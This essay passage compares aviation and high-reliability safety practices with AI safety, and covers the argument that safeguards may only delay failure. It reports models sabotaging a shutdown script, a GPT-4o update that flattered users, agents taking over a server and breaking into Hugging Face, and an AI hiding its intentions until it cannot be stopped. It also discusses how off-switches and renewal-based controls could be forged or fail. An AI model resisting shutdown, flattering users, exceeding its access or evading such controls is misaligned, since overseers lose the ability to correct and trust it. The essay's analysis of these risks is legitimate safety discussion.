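Despite such accidents, flying has become far safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torres estimated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of being killed on a flight fell 39-fold, from one in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, released its latest figures in July 2026. As quoted by Human Progress, they show 2.2 accidents per million departures on scheduled commercial flights in 2025. There were 0.11 fatal accidents per million departures, or about one in nine million. The total accident rate varies from year to year, and ICAO (2025) had put it at 1.87 for 2023 and 2.56 for 2024. Deaths vary even more. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, which defines accidents differently, counted 394 deaths on board in 2025, up from 244 the year before. Two crashes accounted for more than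 three-quarters of the 2025 deaths.

Better engines, radar and training all contributed, so nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement came from any one practice. But several features of the industry make it easier to learn from failures.

An international treaty requires countries to investigate serious aviation accidents to prevent more of them, not to assign blame. But IATA found that only 63 percent of the reports on accidents between 2019 and 2023 were completed as the treaty requires, and only 19 percent in Africa. Africa also has the highest accident rate, though poor investigations may not be the only reason, since countries that can't afford good ones may also lack money for runways and maintenance.

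An industry can learn the same lessons from near misses, with less harm, provided that people hear about them. In 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but not other airlines. Two years later the United States opened a confidential system for reporting near misses, run by NASA so that pilots would not have to report their mistakes to their regulator.

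Regulators also have to certify a new aircraft before it carries passengers, and designs change slowly, so most past experience still applies. The 737 MAX, for example, was a revision of an aircraft from the 1960s. In that case, though, the slow change may also have encouraged people to overlook the new part.

Finally, a single plane crash can kill only a limited number of people. The worst accident in aviation history, a collision of two jumbo jets in Tenerife in 1977, killed 583. The industry survived thousands of crashes, and its present safety record is partly a result of learning from them. This is the main difficulty in applying its methods to a system whose first serious failure could leave no chance to recover and learn.

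### Must complex systems have accidents?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are bound to have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, so small faults combine in ways that nobody foresaw and operators can't quickly understand. They are also tightly coupled, meaning one event leads to the next so fast, and with so little slack, that nobody can intervene.

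Perrow began with the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, while a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted. Perrow thought extra safety devices can make such accidents more likely, because they add complexity. He called such accidents "normal" because he thought they were built into the system, not because they happen often.

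Researchers at Berkeley looked instead at "high-reliability organisations", which seemed to avoid the accidents one would expect of them. In 1987 Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts described flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers, where young and often inexperienced crews launch and land jets on a crowded, moving deck. Even the lowest-ranking sailor can halt a landing that looks unsafe. In a crisis, whoever knows most about the problem makes the decisions, whatever their rank. The crews train constantly, and their superiors encourage them to report their own mistakes.

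Scott Sagan tested both views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by searching the records of the US nuclear forces, which had never had an accidental nuclear detonation or war. He found many near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and somebody had to drive onto the runway to stop them. Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow and that the good record was partly due to luck.

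Like the claim that attackers will eventually break into everything, Perrow's claim has no deadline, so a long safe period can't refute it. But a system can be bound to have accidents and still have very few. The risk of dying on a flight fell 39-fold while aircraft were becoming more complex, so complexity does not determine the accident rate, though no airline industry has brought the rate to zero. Perrow was willing to tolerate aviation and try to improve it, but he wanted to abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power because he thought their worst accidents would do too much harm.

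Designers can also loosen the coupling. Nancy Leveson and colleagues pointed out in 2009 that air traffic controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes. AI developers could similarly make agents wait for approval before taking irreversible actions, but this would make the agents slower and less useful, so competition discourages it.

### Which of these methods work for AI?

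Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also doubt numerical estimates of extinction risk, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that these safety practices can be applied to AI. They recommend resilience, which means preparing in advance to limit harm when it occurs. Their examples for AI systems include fail-safes, which put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and circuit breakers, which stop it when it crosses a preset limit. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, partly because that would create single points of failure.

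Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for resilience depends on how fast AI changes the world. They expect the change to take decades, as it did with electricity, because people and institutions adapt slowly even when the technology improves quickly. That would give societies time to learn from many limited failures. They also doubt that AI will escape human control in the way Yampolskiy expects, so they don't offer resilience as a way to survive a hostile superintelligence.

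Some of aviation's methods already work for current AI. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and it began to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. The company started restoring the previous version three days later. It had first tried the update on a small share of users, but a staged release catches only the problems a company measures, and this test missed the flattery because those users seemed to like the new version.

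Present models also have something close to a safe state, since a chatbot that stops answering rarely hurts anyone. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, would extend this to agents by requiring the company's models to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Such a rule might have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face in July 2026, if they had followed it. But the draft was not yet part of any model's training, and writing a rule does not ensure that a model will follow it.

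Stopping is also less safe once people depend on a system. An AI that manages a power grid or a hospital's drug supply would be more like an aircraft in flight, and its owners would need a simpler system or trained staff ready to take over. People get worse at a job they seldom do, so the staff would become less able to take over as the AI did more of the work.

A superintelligence might resist being stopped. In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave language models maths problems and warned them that a script would shut down their computer before they had finished. Some models sabotaged the script, sometimes even after being told to allow the shutdown. Dung and Mai think it is unclear whether and when current training methods will produce AIs that resist shutdown. They suggest keeping other methods in reserve, much as the airlines kept the old A320 software. One candidate is a proposed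 agent that would have no preference between a longer and a shorter life, and so no reason to work to stay switched on.

The track circuit suggests a more robust approach because its safe state does not depend on the train's cooperation. Developers could give an AI access to computers that expires every few minutes unless a person or a separate system renews it. If the monitoring broke down, the AI would stop. This would work only while the AI ran on machines its developers controlled and could not forge the renewal. A forged renewal would be equivalent to the fault on the Washington Metro. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that a simple off switch may not be enough and outlines a sequence in which containment fails before intervention and recovery do.

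The obstacle to recovering from an AI failure is that models can be copied. Airbus could recall 6,000 aircraft because each had a serial number and an owner who would obey a regulator. If someone steals or publishes an AI model, or the model copies itself, its developer can withdraw the original but not the copies, and perhaps nobody will know how many there are.

Most of the conditions that helped aviation learn are also weaker in AI. No US regulator has to approve a new model before its release, and companies replace their models every few months, so experience with one model quickly goes out of date. Airbus and the regulators recalled 6,000 aircraft after an incident with no serious injuries, whereas OpenAI resumed its tests within days of learning that agents had taken over a server, shortly before the attack on Hugging Face. Governments could improve these conditions by requiring certification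 and full investigations, and companies could help by releasing new models more slowly.

No regulation can make an irrecoverable failure instructive, because nobody would be able to use the lesson. If control can be lost only once, as Yampolskiy and Spellchecker believe, every lesson has to come from near misses. The break-in at Hugging Face was a useful near miss, but an AI that hid its intentions until it could no longer be stopped would produce none. Aviation has no comparable problem, because whether a wing cracks doesn't depend on whether anyone is inspecting it.

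### A safeguard that only delays the fall

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024) that if failure is certain, safeguards may do more harm than good. They describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be kinder to refuse, because the chalk won't prevent the fall but will let her climb higher first, so she may die instead of breaking an ankle.

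Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur. (They suggest counting only events directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safeguards raise the level of power we should expect AI to have reached when it first fails.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

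It follows that we should not provide the safeguards. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and invite anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant to say which premise is false. They exempt ordinary precautions such as aircraft maintenance checklists, because a checklist doesn't make the next failure much more dangerous.

Cappelen and colleagues discuss three kinds of reply. One comes from optimists, who reject the first premise and hope that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, which limits how reliable it can become. They also think near-perfect safety needs very precise control, while almost any careless use of great power does damage. Even if AI strengthened defence and attack equally, a brief imbalance could be disastrous.

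Another reply is to limit the damage from a failure instead of preventing it, as a safe state or a staged release does. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary measures of this kind, but doubt that they could handle a catastrophe, since some damage is irreversible. Such measures may also delay failure or encourage people to build more powerful systems. If a safeguard halves the damage at every level of power, but leads developers to build a system capable of three times as much damage, the eventual failure is one and a half times as bad. Cappelen and colleagues accept, however, that some measures both prevent failures and limit the damage. Their example is a climber who uses handles fixed to the rock and can also grab them during a fall, and they allow that climbing with handles could be a great idea.

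The remaining reply is that a serious early failure might teach people enough to prevent later ones, or that the benefits of AI might outweigh its harms. Cappelen and colleagues doubt both. They argue by analogy that if chalk makes one climb worse, it makes every later climb worse too.

The argument is stronger than it looks, because it holds even if the later failure is uncertain. Suppose that without a safeguard, an AI will fail early and kill 10,000 people. With the safeguard, it has a 90 percent chance of never failing and a 10 percent chance of failing later and killing 10 million. The safeguard then raises expected deaths from 10,000 to one million.

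But this assumes that developers stop building more powerful AI after the early failure. If they repair the damage and carry on without the safeguard until the larger failure also happens, about ten million people die, and the safeguard would have saved an expected nine million. Cappelen and colleagues recognise the problem and give the example of a terrorist who plans to attack a village, then a town, then a city, when we can stop only the attack on the village. Saving the village makes the first successful attack larger, but we should obviously still save it. Cappelen and colleagues answer that the later disasters are less certain with AI, and that an early disaster might make later ones less likely. So far, though, AI companies have gone on to build more powerful models after every accident.

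The second premise also has a limit. Once an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, more power can hardly make extinction worse, and delaying extinction gives billions of people more years to live. Cappelen and colleagues reply that some outcomes may be worse than extinction, such as an AI that tortures people for ever, but they concede that if damage has a maximum, the argument applies only until AI is powerful enough to cause it.

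Even someone who accepts all four premises can still support halting the development of more capable AI. Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on certain kinds of AI research as one possible consequence of their argument. Yampolskiy, who is as sure of failure as their first premise requires, wants a permanent ban on superintelligence.
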